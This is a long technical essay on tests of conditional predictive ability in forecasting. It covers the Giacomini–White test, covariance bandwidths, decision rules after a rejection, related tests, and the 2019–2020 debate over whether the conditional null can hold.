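Theorem 5 of the working paper proves that T has a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom in large samples under the conditional null. Its conditions resemble those of the one-step theorem, except that the long-run covariance matrix must be positive definite. The theorem also shows that the probability of rejection approaches one if the average products stay away from zero.

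A regression program can produce nearly the same value as T if it uses a HAC covariance matrix for the coefficients and jointly tests that all of them, including the constant, are zero. As in the one-step case, the only difference is that the program uses residuals where T uses loss differences.

### The weights must approach 1

The theorem requires $w_{n,j}$ to approach 1 at every lag from 1 to τ − 1 as n grows. Newey–West weights do so only if the bandwidth M grows with the sample. With M fixed at τ, which means τ − 1 lags, the weights stay below 1 however large the sample is. In the persistent-state example with four-step forecasts, the nominal 5% test then rejects about 12% of the time in large samples.

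This mistake is easy to make because, in theory, the correlation stops at lag τ − 1, and software requires the user to enter a number of lags. McCracken reported in 2019 that Giacomini and White themselves suggest a bandwidth equal to the horizon. In his simulations, the sample-based rule $M=\lfloor 4(n/100)^{2/9}\rfloor+1$ controlled size at least as well.

That rule satisfies the theory in the limit but grows very slowly. It gives M = 5 for 100 forecasts and M = 7 for 1,000. For 12-step forecasts with equal shocks and n = 1,000, a test of the mean alone would still reject about 18% of the time. McCracken's own results are better because the shocks in his simulations fade by half each period. For his 2020 paper, he generated data that satisfy the conditional null and used a constant and the latest observed loss difference as the test function. With a window of 75 observations, the nominal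 5% test rejected this often:

| Forecasts | One step | Three steps | Twelve steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 25% | 40% |
| 75 | 8% | 16% | 16% |
| 175 | 6% | 13% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 8% | 8% |

Estimating a whole matrix is part of the difficulty. With only a constant in the test function, the 12-step rate for 25 forecasts was 17%.

In *Self-Normalized Tests for Multistep Conditional Predictive Ability*, Chen and Lai (2026) found similar distortions at shorter horizons. Their HAC version used the default settings of R's NeweyWest function, which has no argument for the horizon. With a highly persistent predictor, a nominal 5% test of two-step forecasts rejected a true null 16% of the time with 50 forecasts and 12% with 400. Chen and Lai say that the problem worsens with persistence, as their tables show, and with the horizon, though the three-step rates (12% and 10%) are lower than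 the two-step ones. They propose a self-normalized test that needs no bandwidth.

### Equal weights and the inverse matrix

The simplest way to satisfy the theorem is to set every weight to 1, as Hansen and Hodrick did. The estimated variance can then be negative, which is easy to notice when there is only one variable. With several variables, every estimated variance on the diagonal can be positive while some combination of the averages has a negative one, so the matrix is not positive definite.

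Suppose that a two-step test with two variables yields the products 3, 1, −1, −3 and 1, 3, −3, −1. Equal weights give

$$\tilde\Omega=\begin{pmatrix}7.5&6.5\\6.5&3.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The difference between the two series is 2, −2, 2, −2, and its estimated variance is 7.5 + 3.5 − 2(6.5) = −2, even though both individual variances look reasonable.

Such a matrix usually still has an inverse, so a program will report a result. If a record of 100 forecasts produced this matrix and average products of 0.5 and −0.5, T would be −37.5, which is impossible for a chi-squared variable. If both averages were 0.5, T would be 3.1, which looks like an ordinary failure to reject. Because a positive T can hide the problem, the researcher should check that all the eigenvalues of the matrix are positive. Treating a negative variance as zero, as Diebold and Mariano suggest, does not help, because a matrix with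 a zero eigenvalue has no inverse.

With M = 2, Newey–West weights give a positive definite matrix from the same products, with diagonal entries 6.25 and 4.25 and off-diagonal entries of 4.75. But the weights no longer guarantee a positive semidefinite matrix if a program computes them with a large M and then drops all lags beyond τ − 1, as the formula for $\tilde\Omega$ seems to suggest. With two-step forecasts, any weight above ½ on the first lag can produce a negative variance if the later lags are missing. Keeping all M − 1 lags is safer. Under the conditional null the extra autocovariances are zero on average, so including them adds noise but no bias in large samples.

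Even a positive definite matrix can be nearly singular. Chen and Lai warn that this can happen when the horizon is long or the data are persistent. A small error in the matrix then causes a large error in T.

### Which lagged loss difference to use

The latest loss difference the forecaster knows at t is $\Delta L_t$, which belongs to the forecast made at t − τ. In a data set with one row per period, the loss difference must therefore be lagged by τ rows, whether the rows are indexed by forecast date or outcome date. If the statistical office publishes the outcome d periods late, the lag must be τ + d rows.

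Lagging by one row instead puts $\Delta L_{t+\tau-1}$ in the test function. For a four-step forecast, this loss difference depends on an outcome three periods after the forecast date. In the ±c example, neighboring errors share three of their four shocks, so its coefficient is 0.75 even though the conditional null is true. A better covariance matrix cannot fix this, because the regression correctly estimates a relationship that no forecaster could have used.

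Using the correct lag reduces the sample by τ observations. With 25 forecasts at a 12-step horizon, 13 remain, which helps to explain the 40% rejection rate in McCracken's simulations. At 24 steps, only one remains, and McCracken could not compute the statistic.

### A procedure

1. For each forecast date t, compute $\Delta L_{t+\tau}$ and store it in the row for t.
2. Build $h_t$ from a constant and a few variables known at t. If the lagged loss difference is one of them, use the value from τ rows earlier and drop the first τ rows. Call the number of remaining rows n.
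3. Multiply each variable by the loss difference to get $Z_{t+\tau}$, and average the products to get $\bar Z$.
4. Choose a bandwidth M that exceeds τ and grows with n. One simple choice is τ plus the cube root of n, rounded up, which gives M = 10 for 200 four-step forecasts.
5. Compute $\tilde\Omega$ with weights 1 − j/M on all lags from 1 to M − 1, and check that its eigenvalues are positive.
6. Compute $T=n\bar Z'\tilde\Omega^{-1}\bar Z$ and compare it with the chi-squared critical value for q degrees of freedom.
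7. Repeat with a smaller and a larger M, and report whether the conclusion changes.

The rule in step 4 is a compromise, not an optimum. In the persistent-state example with 200 forecasts, the remaining bias gives a rejection rate of about 7%, compared with 12% when M equals τ. Noise in the estimated matrix adds further error.

A large M also limits how big T can get. With Newey–West weights and products that are not demeaned, T cannot exceed (n + M − 1)/M. For 75 usable 12-step forecasts, the rule gives M = 17 and a maximum of 91/17 = 5.35. A test with two variables needs a T of 5.99 to reject, so it could never do so. Replacing the loss differences with regression residuals removes this ceiling but causes more false rejections in short samples. In such cases, the record is probably too short for a conventional HAC test.

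### What software does

The R function in *gw test* has no argument for the horizon. Its default test function lags the loss difference by one row, and its documentation does not name a covariance estimator.

The function is part of the forecastdom package, whose example compares US inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a naive forecast equal to the previous quarter's inflation, at horizons of zero to four quarters. The example uses the same default call at every horizon, and the test does not reject its null hypothesis at any of them. The accompanying text attributes this partly to accounting for autocorrelation.

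But the default lag is valid only for the current-quarter forecast. A survey respondent predicting next quarter does not yet know this quarter's inflation, so the latest usable loss difference is from two quarters before the quarter being forecast. At the four-quarter horizon, it is from five quarters before. The benchmark also has a timing problem, because it always uses inflation from the quarter just before the one being forecast, even when the competing survey forecast is a year old. These results are therefore not valid tests of the conditional null beyond the current quarter.

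The Python function *gw_giacomini_white*, in the macroforecast package, takes two series of losses but no test function, horizon or number of lags, although the package's design notes require its tests to correct for autocorrelation and to report the number of lags. According to the documentation, the test also works with expanding windows, which Giacomini and White's theory excludes.

A program may accept the forecast horizon as an argument without using it in the covariance. In the R package described in *Reality Check and Predictive Ability Tests for Forecast Evaluation* (Jedrzejewska, 2026), the Diebold–Mariano test's horizon argument affects only the small-sample correction. A separate setting controls the HAC estimator and defaults to 5, even for 12-step forecasts.

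For multi-step forecasts, a general regression command with an explicit HAC option is safer than a function named after the test. The user has to set the lag of the loss difference and the bandwidth, but can see both.

### Choosing the covariance

The right covariance estimator depends on both the null hypothesis and the horizon. Only the conditional null implies that the autocovariances are zero beyond lag τ − 1. Under an unconditional null, relative accuracy can persist much longer, and rolling estimation windows can create autocorrelation even at a one-step horizon.

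| Null hypothesis | One-step forecasts | Multi-step forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Second-moment matrix of the products, no lags | HAC, with weights approaching 1 on lags 1 to τ − 1 |
| Unconditional, forecasts taken as given | No lags if loss differences are uncorrelated, otherwise HAC | HAC, with lags beyond τ − 1 if relative accuracy persists |
| Unconditional, finite-sample, rolling window | HAC, with enough lags to cover the effect of the window | HAC, with enough lags to cover both the window and the horizon |
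| Unconditional, finite-sample, fixed window | None is valid | None is valid |
| Unconditional, population coefficients, non-nested models | Long-run variance plus West's terms for estimation error, where these are not zero | The same, with HAC estimates that allow for overlap |

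## Choosing a forecast after rejection: the decision rule and its uses since 2006

When the Giacomini–White test rejects, something in the test function has helped predict the loss difference. A forecaster can try to use that relationship to choose the next forecast.

### From coefficients to a choice

Giacomini and White proposed a two-step rule in their working paper. The first step is the test. If it rejects, the forecaster takes the regression of the loss difference on the test function, fitted to every forecast whose outcome is already known, and inserts today's values of the test function:

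$$\widehat{\Delta L}_{t+\tau}=h_t'\hat\beta .$$

The forecaster uses g if the predicted loss difference is above a threshold c, and f if it is below c. Giacomini and White let the user choose c, and they set it to zero in their application. A forecaster who has to pay more for g could set c to the extra cost, measured in units of loss.

Suppose the test function contains a constant and the latest known loss difference, with estimated coefficients of 0.1 and 0.2. If g has just done better by 1, the predicted loss difference is 0.1 + 0.2(1) = 0.3, and the rule picks g. If f has just done better by 2, the prediction is 0.1 − 0.2(2) = −0.3, and the rule picks f. The predicted difference is zero when the latest difference is −0.5, so the rule picks g unless f has just done better by more than 0.5.

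A rejection is not evidence for each of these choices separately. For example, two equally common states might have 100 forecasts each, with loss differences that have a variance of 1 around their state averages. The estimated average is +0.5 in the first state and −0.02 in the second, each with a standard error of 0.1. The joint test rejects easily because of the first state. The rule then picks f in the second state, although −0.02 is only a fifth of a standard error from zero. Switching to f does no harm if the two forecasts are equally good there, but the forecaster has no evidence for the switch.

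### How often the rule would have picked each method

The test statistic has no sign, so a rejection does not name a winner. Giacomini and White therefore also report the proportion of past dates on which the rule would have picked g:

$$I=\frac1n\sum_t \mathbf 1\{h_t'\hat\beta>0\},$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. A value near 1 or 0 means that the fitted regression favors the same method almost all the time. In the earlier two-state example, I is one half, and the forecaster should use both methods.

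The proportion counts dates but ignores the size of the loss difference on each. In the earlier recession example, f is better by 1 in expansions and the economy is in recession 20% of the time. Suppose now that g is better by 5 in recessions. The rule picks f on 80% of dates, but the average loss difference is 0.8(−1) + 0.2(5) = +0.2, so someone who had to choose one method permanently should choose g. Giacomini and White also recommend plotting the predicted loss differences over time, which shows their size as well as their sign.

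The proportion, I, is not evidence against the null either. If the fitted constant is 0.01 and the other coefficients are zero, I is 100%, even when the 0.01 is pure noise.

Looking back with the fitted regression also makes the rule look better than it is, because its coefficients come from the whole record and a forecaster at an early date could not have known them. This is especially so when the rejection was a mistake. Suppose that the conditional null is true and there are again 100 forecasts in each of two states, with a variance of 1. In the samples where a 5% test rejects, the fitted rule appears to have lowered the average loss by about 0.09 compared with always using f, although the true reduction is zero. In the earlier two-state example, where g is better by 0.3 half the time, the true reduction is 0.15, so the false reduction is more than half as large as a real and fairly strong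 one.

A fairer check is to re-estimate the regression at each date from the outcomes known by then, pick a forecast, and record its loss. The researcher can then compare the switching rule with f and g in the usual way, as a third forecasting method. Giacomini and White did not report such a comparison. They said that a rejection "raises the possibility" of selecting the better method, and that they were working on richer rules, including ways to combine the two forecasts.

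### The original application

In the working paper's application, Giacomini and White study how to forecast with far more predictors than a regression can easily handle. They forecast eight monthly US series at horizons of 1, 6 and 12 months. Four of the series measure real activity (industrial production, personal income, manufacturing and trade sales, and employment), and the other four are price indexes.

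Giacomini and White tried sequential selection, which deletes predictors; Bayesian shrinkage, which keeps them all; and James Stock and Mark Watson's diffusion indexes, which compress the predictors into at most 12 common factors and use those in the regression. Before the sequential search, Giacomini and White averaged groups of nearly identical predictors, which cut the number from 145 to 130. They then tested for significance at the 1% level.

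For a one-month forecast of a series that its own past does little to explain, the shrinkage would cut the coefficient on a predictor used by itself to only about 20% of its least-squares value, and the coefficient on the latest value of the series to about 86%. The two benchmarks were an autoregression and a random walk, which here predicts the average growth rate in the window.

Each rolling window covered about 150 months, the shortest that allowed the full regression to be estimated and tested. That left 317 one-month forecasts and 295 twelve-month forecasts. The tests used a 10% significance level.

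Shrinkage did best for real activity. Here are the results against the autoregression under squared error, with the p-value first and then the share of dates on which the rule would have picked shrinkage:

| Series | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.001, 93% | 0.057, 98% | 0.088, 99% |
| Personal income | 0.199, 93% | 0.020, 100% | 0.095, 100% |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.001, 97% | 0.001, 100% | 0.013, 97% |
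| Employment | 0.066, 99% | 0.086, 99% | 0.048, 97% |

This is how shrinkage wins 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is personal income at one month, where the rule would have picked shrinkage on 93% of dates but the test does not reject. The number of wins falls to 6 at the 5% level, and to 9 under absolute error at the 10% level. Diffusion indexes beat the autoregression in 7 of the 12 comparisons under squared error and in 4 under absolute error.

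Giacomini and White conclude that, for prices, the three methods are mostly indistinguishable from the autoregression. Under squared error, this is true only of diffusion indexes, which won 3 of 12 comparisons and lost none. Shrinkage and sequential selection each lost 8 of 12. The method that did best for real activity was therefore a poor choice for inflation at the longer horizons.

In most of the rejections, the conditional rule would have picked the same method nearly every time. One of the few exceptions is the comparison of sequential selection with the random walk for one-month employment forecasts under absolute error, where the p-value is 0.036. The published table marks this as a defeat for sequential selection, even though the rule would have picked it on 40% of dates.

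I would not lean on any single p-value here — 

the four sets of results contain 480 of them, and about 48 would fall below 0.10 even if every null hypothesis were true. The 6- and 12-month results need extra care. Giacomini and White describe all the tests as applications of Theorem 1, their one-step result, and name no bandwidth for the longer horizons. If they left out the autocovariances there, those p-values are probably too small.

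The theory also does not cover the comparison between the autoregression and the random walk for sales at 12 months. These two benchmarks have a p-value of 1.000 against each other, and every other method has the same p-value against both, probably because the autoregression never selected any lags, which made the two forecasts identical.

The article's application compared the statistical methods described above. *Replicating Giacomini & White (2006)*, part of the documentation for the forecastdom software, wrongly says that the application compared inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with those in the Greenbook, the internal forecast of the Federal Reserve's staff.

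### Electricity prices and estimation error

Giacomini and White's conditional and unconditional tests both account for estimation error, because both concern losses at the estimated coefficients. Electricity-price forecasters sometimes prefer the conditional test on the grounds that it accounts for estimation error and the Diebold–Mariano test does not, but it does not do so because of the conditioning.

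An electricity forecaster who only wants to know which model has the lower average loss gains nothing from adding yesterday's loss difference to the test function.

A forecaster who tests each hour of the day separately could use the results as a decision rule, choosing one model for the night and another for the evening peak. But if the two models are equally good at every hour, 24 tests at the 5% level will produce an average of 1.2 false rejections.

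### When the boundary between states is unknown

A researcher who suspects that relative accuracy depends on market volatility still has to decide what counts as high volatility. Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2020), in *Comparing Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, let the data choose the boundary. In the simplest version of their model,

$$\Delta L_{t+\tau}=\mu+\theta\,\mathbf 1\{S_t\le\kappa\}+u_{t+\tau},$$

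where S is the state variable and κ the unknown threshold. The null hypothesis is that μ and θ are both zero. If κ were known, this would be the Giacomini–White regression with a constant and an indicator.

Since the threshold is not known, the researcher computes the Wald statistic at every candidate threshold, usually between the 15th and 85th percentiles of S, and takes the largest value or an average. Searching over thresholds raises the largest statistic even when the null is true, so a test using chi-squared critical values would reject too often. Odendahl and colleagues simulate the critical values instead. They multiply each period's contribution to the regression by a random draw from a standard normal distribution, recompute the statistics at all the thresholds, and repeat this many times.

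The averaged statistic controls size better in short records. In simulations with non-nested models and a window of 100, a nominal 5% test rejected this often:

| Forecasts | Average over thresholds | Largest over thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.4% | 12.0% |
| 100 | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| 200 | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 5.2% | 5.5% |

To measure power, Odendahl and colleagues made one forecast better when S was below its median and the other better by the same amount when S was above it. Their tests detected the pattern more often as the gap grew, while the rejection rates of two older tests stayed near their nominal size. These were the Diebold–Mariano test and Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi's fluctuation test, which looks for changes in relative accuracy over time. When one forecast was better by a constant amount, the Diebold–Mariano test was only slightly more powerful than the new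 tests.

These simulations leave out the most natural competitor, a conditional test with S in the test function. Odendahl and colleagues group Giacomini and White's approach with tests of constant relative performance, but only the unconditional version belongs there. In their design S is normally distributed, and a conditional test with a constant and S would also detect the pattern. For small gaps, this test would need about 57% more forecasts than one with the correct indicator. The threshold test is most useful when the change is abrupt and the researcher has no good guess about where it occurs.

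Their application concerns the US equity premium, the return on stocks minus the return on a safe asset, from 1940 to 2017. The benchmark forecast was the average premium in a rolling window, and the competing models used financial predictors. When stock-market volatility was high, the models with predictors did significantly worse than the benchmark. When volatility was low, long-term bond yields or the spread between interest rates gave small improvements. The unconditional test and the fluctuation test did not reject equal accuracy.

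The obvious rule is to use the average in volatile markets and consider the predictors in calm ones. A forecaster can follow this rule only if the state is known when the forecast is chosen. Odendahl and colleagues allow the state variable S to be measured at the time of the outcome instead of the time of the forecast. A rejection based on such a variable can explain past performance, but a forecaster can't use it to choose the next forecast.

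### More than two methods

Giacomini and White compared their five methods in pairs, which takes ten tests for each series, horizon and loss function. The tests may reject equal predictive ability for the first and third methods even if they do not reject it for the first and second or for the second and third.

Borup and Thyrsgaard (2017), in *Statistical tests for equal predictive ability across multiple forecasting methods*, test all the methods jointly. Five methods have only four linearly independent loss differences, because subtracting these from one another gives the rest. With two variables in the test function, the joint hypothesis sets 4 × 2 = 8 average products to zero, so the 5% critical value comes from a chi-squared distribution with eight degrees of freedom and is 15.51. The covariance matrix then has 36 entries to estimate, compared with 3 in a pairwise test. The paper also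 introduces two corrections for small samples.

Borup and Thyrsgaard's decision rule sorts forecasting methods into groups instead of selecting a single best one. It resembles the model confidence set, a procedure that tests whether all the remaining methods are equally accurate, removes the worst if the test rejects equality, and repeats until the test no longer rejects. Their rule applies this idea to conditional accuracy, so methods in the same group are statistically indistinguishable given current information. A forecaster could average the forecasts in the top group, whose membership can change as conditions do.

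Someone with an established benchmark may have a narrower question: is there any situation in which a competitor would be better? Jia Li, Zhipeng Liao and Rogier Quaedvlieg developed a test of conditional superior predictive ability for this purpose. If f is the benchmark and x is the conditioning variable, the null hypothesis is

$$E[\Delta L_{t+\tau}\mid x_t=x]\le 0\quad\text{for every value of }x\text{ and every competitor } g .$$

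The conditional null of Giacomini and White sets the expected loss difference between f and a competitor to zero in every state x, so it is false whenever f is strictly better in some state. The null here allows f to be better and is false only if a competitor has lower expected loss in some state. The test estimates the expected loss of f minus that of each competitor as a flexible curve in x and checks whether any curve rises significantly above zero. Its critical values account for the search over states and competitors.

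In the earlier two-state example, f and g both fail as benchmarks because each is worse than the other in one state, which gives the forecaster a reason to switch between them. If f were instead better by 0.3 in one state and equal to g in the other, the Giacomini–White null would still be false, but f would satisfy the superiority null and the forecaster would never have a reason to use g.

### Outcomes measured with error

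All these tests require the outcome, which forecasters often know only as an estimate. Unpredictable measurement error does not change the expected loss difference under squared error, but it can reverse the ranking under absolute error. Suppose that the true outcome is 0, f predicts 0 and g predicts −1. The measured outcome is −1 with probability 0.9 and +9 with probability 0.1, so the measurement is right on average. The expected losses are:

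| Loss function and outcome | f | g | Loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, true outcome | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Absolute error, measured outcome | 1.8 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Squared error, true outcome | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Squared error, measured outcome | 9 | 10 | −1 |

The perfect forecast loses under absolute error because g happens to match the usual measurement.

Yannick Hoga and Timo Dimitriadis, in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, worked out exactly which loss functions are immune. They are the Bregman losses, which for a forecast x have the form

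$$L(Y,x)=a(Y)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(Y-x),$$

where φ is a strictly convex function and a(Y) does not depend on the forecast. Setting φ(x) = x² and a(Y) = Y² gives squared error. In the loss difference a(Y) cancels, and what remains is a straight-line function of Y:

$$\Delta L=\big[\phi'(g)-\phi'(f)\big]Y+\text{terms known at the forecast date}.$$

Its conditional expectation therefore depends only on the conditional mean of Y, which unpredictable noise does not change.

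Forecasters minimize the expected value of a Bregman loss by reporting the mean, so only forecasts of the mean can be compared safely in this way. Hoga and Dimitriadis also prove that a loss function must still be a Bregman loss even if it only has to preserve the ranking of the forecasts under noise, and not the size of the difference. They note that researchers have often used absolute error to compare forecasts of inflation and GDP growth, and they advise extreme caution in interpreting the results. In their simulations, the distortions from unsuitable loss functions worsened with more data.

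Even with a suitable loss function, the way the outcome is measured affects the test's power. Hoga and Dimitriadis compared forecasts of US GDP growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, scoring them against GDP measured from spending, GDP measured from income, and an estimate that combines the two. Forecasts made one quarter ahead should beat those made two or four quarters ahead, so a good test should reject equal predictive ability. The evidence for the more recent forecasts was stronger when the measurement was more precise. Later revisions of the spending figure also gave clearer results than earlier ones.

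For a forecaster who wants to act on the result, revised figures are the better choice for the loss differences that the regression explains. But the test function can contain only what was available at each forecast date, so any lagged loss difference in it should use the figures published by then.

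## Can two forecasts be conditionally equal? The dispute of 2019–2020

When a conditional test does not reject, a researcher may conclude that the two forecasts could be equally good given what the forecaster knew. This assumes that two different forecasts can be equally good in this sense. Michael McCracken, in two working papers, and Yinchu Zhu and Allan Timmermann, in a third, found that forecasts from estimated models can meet this condition only in very unusual circumstances.

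### The midpoint condition

Let $\mu_t=E[Y_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]$ be the true conditional mean of the outcome. Given $\mathcal F_t$, a forecast's expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between the forecast and $\mu_t$. Two different forecasts therefore have the same expected squared error only if one is above $\mu_t$ and the other is below it by the same amount.

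Taking the conditional expectation of the earlier formula for the squared-error loss difference gives the same result:

$$E[\Delta L_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]=(g_t-f_t)(2\mu_t-f_t-g_t).$$

This is zero only if the forecasts are identical or

$$\mu_t=\tfrac12(f_t+g_t).$$

If f is 2 and g is 4, the conditional null holds only if the true mean is exactly 3. If the mean is 3.1, g has an expected advantage of 2(6.2 − 6) = 0.4. The null requires the midpoint of the two forecasts to equal the true mean at every date. The earlier pair, which always missed the mean by c in opposite directions, meets this requirement by construction.

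McCracken credits Zhu and Timmermann with showing that the condition is necessary and sufficient, but Giacomini and White had already proved both directions in their 2003 working paper. Other Bregman loss functions replace the midpoint with a different function of f and g, but the true mean must still equal that function's value exactly.

McCracken illustrated the condition in 2020 with three banks that forecast monthly US inflation. If Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan have equal conditional accuracy, expected inflation is the average of their two forecasts every month. Suppose they forecast 0.2% and 0.4%, so expected inflation is 0.3%. If Goldman Sachs has the same conditional accuracy, its forecast must also be 0.1 percentage points from 0.3%, so it must match one of the other two. Yet all three banks could easily be equally accurate on average.

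The same argument limits joint tests of several methods. Under squared error, the null hypothesis of Borup and Thyrsgaard's test can hold for five methods only if the methods produce at most two different forecasts at each date.

### Why estimated forecasts usually miss the midpoint

Estimated coefficients contain errors that depend on which observations are in the window. The midpoint of the two forecasts can equal the true mean only if these errors cancel exactly or the outcome responds to them. Zhu and Timmermann call the second possibility "quite unnatural", because economists do not normally think that the economy's behavior depends on how a model is estimated.

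The earlier example of independent outcomes with mean 0.2 and variance 1 shows the problem. Forecast f is always zero, and g is the average of the latest 25 outcomes, written $\bar Y_t$. The two tie on average, but the midpoint is $\bar Y_t/2$, which averages 0.1 instead of 0.2. The conditional expectation of the loss difference is

$$E[\Delta L_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]=0.2^2-(\bar Y_t-0.2)^2 .$$

When the latest average is 0.2, g is exactly right and has an expected advantage of 0.04. When it is 0.6, f has an expected advantage of 0.12. If the outcomes are normally distributed, g is the better forecast about 68% of the time, but f's advantage is larger when f is better.

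These two forecasts are nested, since g becomes f when the estimated mean is set to zero. Zhu and Timmermann prove a similar result for a regression with a constant and one predictor and a smaller model that omits one of those two terms. They choose the true coefficients so that the two models have the same total expected loss over the evaluation sample. The conditional null is still false, because the estimation errors in the two forecasts do not cancel.

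In their non-nested case, the outcome depends on two predictors and each model uses one:

$$Y_{t+1}=\beta_1x_{1t}+\beta_2x_{2t}+\varepsilon_{t+1},\qquad f_t=\hat\beta_{1t}x_{1t},\qquad g_t=\hat\beta_{2t}x_{2t}.$$

If both forecasters knew the true coefficients, the midpoint of their forecasts would be half the true mean, so the null would require that mean always to be zero. With estimated coefficients, $\hat\beta_{1t}x_{1t}+\hat\beta_{2t}x_{2t}$ would have to equal twice the true mean at every date. Zhu and Timmermann show that both results also hold with expanding windows.

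Zhu and Timmermann's most general result does not depend on a particular model or estimator. A rolling-window forecast uses only recent data, so the midpoint of two such forecasts also depends only on recent data. If the true conditional mean also depends on data from before the window, it cannot always equal the midpoint. The null therefore requires that observations older than the window add nothing to the conditional mean, a condition they call finite dependence.

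Many standard models violate this condition, including moving-average models, in which past shocks affect the current outcome directly. Take $Y_{t+1}=\varepsilon_{t+1}+\tfrac12\varepsilon_t$. A forecaster has to work out the latest shock from past outcomes, which gives

$$\mu_t=\tfrac12Y_t-\tfrac14Y_{t-1}+\tfrac18Y_{t-2}-\cdots$$

The sum has infinitely many terms, so the null is false for any finite window. But with a window of 60 observations, the first observation left out has a weight of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. No test could detect a violation that small. Finite dependence matters in practice only when old observations keep an appreciable weight.

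Estimation error is the more serious obstacle, and it remains when finite dependence holds. In the 2022 revision of their paper, Zhu and Timmermann consider autoregressions with a fixed number of lags. With one lag, the true mean is $\rho Y_t$ and the forecasts are $\hat\beta_{1t}Y_t$ and $\hat\beta_{2t}Y_t$, where $\hat\beta_{1t}$ and $\hat\beta_{2t}$ are different estimates of $\rho$. The null requires the average of the two estimates to equal $\rho$ at every date. But each estimate depends on older observations in the window, so their average changes over time, whereas $\rho$ is constant.

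### A process built to satisfy the null

McCracken found a case in which the null is true. He again compared a forecast of zero with the average of the latest m outcomes, but let the outcome follow

$$Y_{t+1}=\tfrac12\bar Y_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

The true mean is half the rolling average, the midpoint of the two forecasts, so the loss difference is $2\bar Y_t\varepsilon_{t+1}$. Nothing known at date t predicts the shock, so the loss difference has a conditional expectation of zero. The process is an autoregression with m lags whose coefficients all equal 1/(2m). For a 25-month window, the coefficient is 0.02 on each of the latest 25 months and zero on earlier months.

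He also built a process for a fixed window. Its first m outcomes are pure noise, with shocks twice as large as later ones. Every later outcome varies around half the average of the first m.

McCracken's rolling process is consistent with Zhu and Timmermann's general results because it does not meet their conditions. Its conditional mean depends on exactly the m observations in the window, so finite dependence holds. The result for autoregressions applies when the estimates can still vary with the lags in the true process held fixed, which is usually the case when the window is longer than the number of lags. In McCracken's process, the window length equals the number of lags, so the lags completely determine the rolling average.

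At longer horizons, McCracken's process includes moving-average shocks, which are on Zhu and Timmermann's list of violations. It still satisfies the null for τ-step forecasts because those shocks all arrive after the forecast date. The finite-dependence requirement applies to the conditional mean at the forecast horizon, where the process meets it.

The counterexample does refute the strongest wording in the June 2020 version of Zhu and Timmermann's paper, whose abstract says that the null "cannot be valid" with a rolling window. McCracken had already published both processes in 2019. Zhu and Timmermann's August 2022 revision says instead that the required condition "fails in many situations", and it includes two examples from a referee in which the null is true. In one, the outcome is half of one moving average plus half of another, plus noise, and each forecaster uses one of the two averages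 at full weight. Each forecaster therefore omits one average and doubles the weight on the other, and these mistakes cancel when the two forecasts are averaged.

McCracken shows that the null can hold, but he calls the examples strange and very unlikely to occur in economic data, and he could not find one for a broader class of regression models. The process also has to match the forecaster's window for the null to hold. If the economy follows the 25-month process and the forecaster switches to a 75-month window, the null becomes false.

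### What the simulations measured

Giacomini and White used the midpoint condition in their 2003 working paper to simulate data for which the null was true. They started with changes in monthly US consumer price inflation from 1959 to 1998 and made two sets of rolling forecasts, one from the sample mean and one from a first-order autoregression. They replaced the actual outcomes with the midpoint of the two forecasts plus normal noise. Across five window lengths and three noise variances, a nominal 10% test rejected the null between 8.8% and 9.9% of the time.

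These simulations support the chi-squared approximation for one-step forecasts. They do not show that the null can arise in real forecasting, because they never use the artificial outcomes to estimate the models. McCracken makes a related criticism of the published article. He says it simulated loss differences directly, without specifying a process and forecasting methods that would produce them.

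The working paper's power simulations use an even less natural process. To give the loss difference a first autocorrelation of ρ, Giacomini and White moved the outcome's mean away from the midpoint by

$$\frac{\rho\,\Delta L_t}{2(g_t-f_t)} .$$

If ρ is 0.2, the latest loss difference is 1, and the forecasts differ by only 0.01, the mean has to move by 10. So the good power they reported is against a pattern that ordinary forecasting models are unlikely to produce.

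In McCracken's simulations, the outcomes do feed back into the forecasts. For one-step forecasts with only a constant in the test function, a nominal 5% test rejected a true null 4% to 7% of the time at every sample size. Adding the latest loss difference worsened the size distortion in short samples, with the rejection rate reaching the 40% reported earlier for 25 twelve-step forecasts. When McCracken ignored the changing variance of the loss difference, the one-step test rejected 16% to 19% of the time even with 1,000 forecasts.

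To measure power, McCracken gave the forecaster a different window from the one built into the process. These are the rejection rates for one-step forecasts, using a constant and the latest loss difference:

| Window in the process | Forecaster's window | 25 forecasts | 175 forecasts | 1,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 (null true) | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| 25 | 75 | 15% | 9% | 8% |
| 75 | 175 | 12% | 9% | 6% |
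| 75 | 25 | 12% | 13% | 40% |
| 175 | 25 | 12% | 16% | 67% |

McCracken argues that if the null is almost certainly false, a test should at least be good at detecting that, and this one usually is not. But the violations in these experiments are small. When the process has a window of 75 and the forecaster uses 25, the mean squared error is about 1.007 for the forecast of zero and about 1.033 for the rolling average. This gap is about 6% of the standard deviation of a single loss difference, so even a test aimed directly at the average loss difference would need roughly 2,400 forecasts to detect it 80% of the time.

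The test does much better in McCracken's experiments when the violation is large. In one set, he built the process to satisfy the null for three-step forecasts and then tested one-step forecasts. The latest shocks help predict the next outcome but barely affect either forecast. With 75 forecasts and a window of 25, the test rejected the null 78% of the time with the lagged loss difference and 13% of the time with only a constant. McCracken describes the test's power as generally low, which is fair for mismatched windows but not for this case.

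### Testing the midpoint directly

Zhu and Timmermann's revision also turns the midpoint condition into a test. Let ξ be the error of the average forecast,

$$\xi_{t+1}=Y_{t+1}-\tfrac12(f_t+g_t).$$

If the forecasts always differ, the conditional null is true exactly when nothing known at date t predicts ξ. A researcher can therefore multiply ξ by a test function and check whether the average product is zero, as in the Giacomini–White test.

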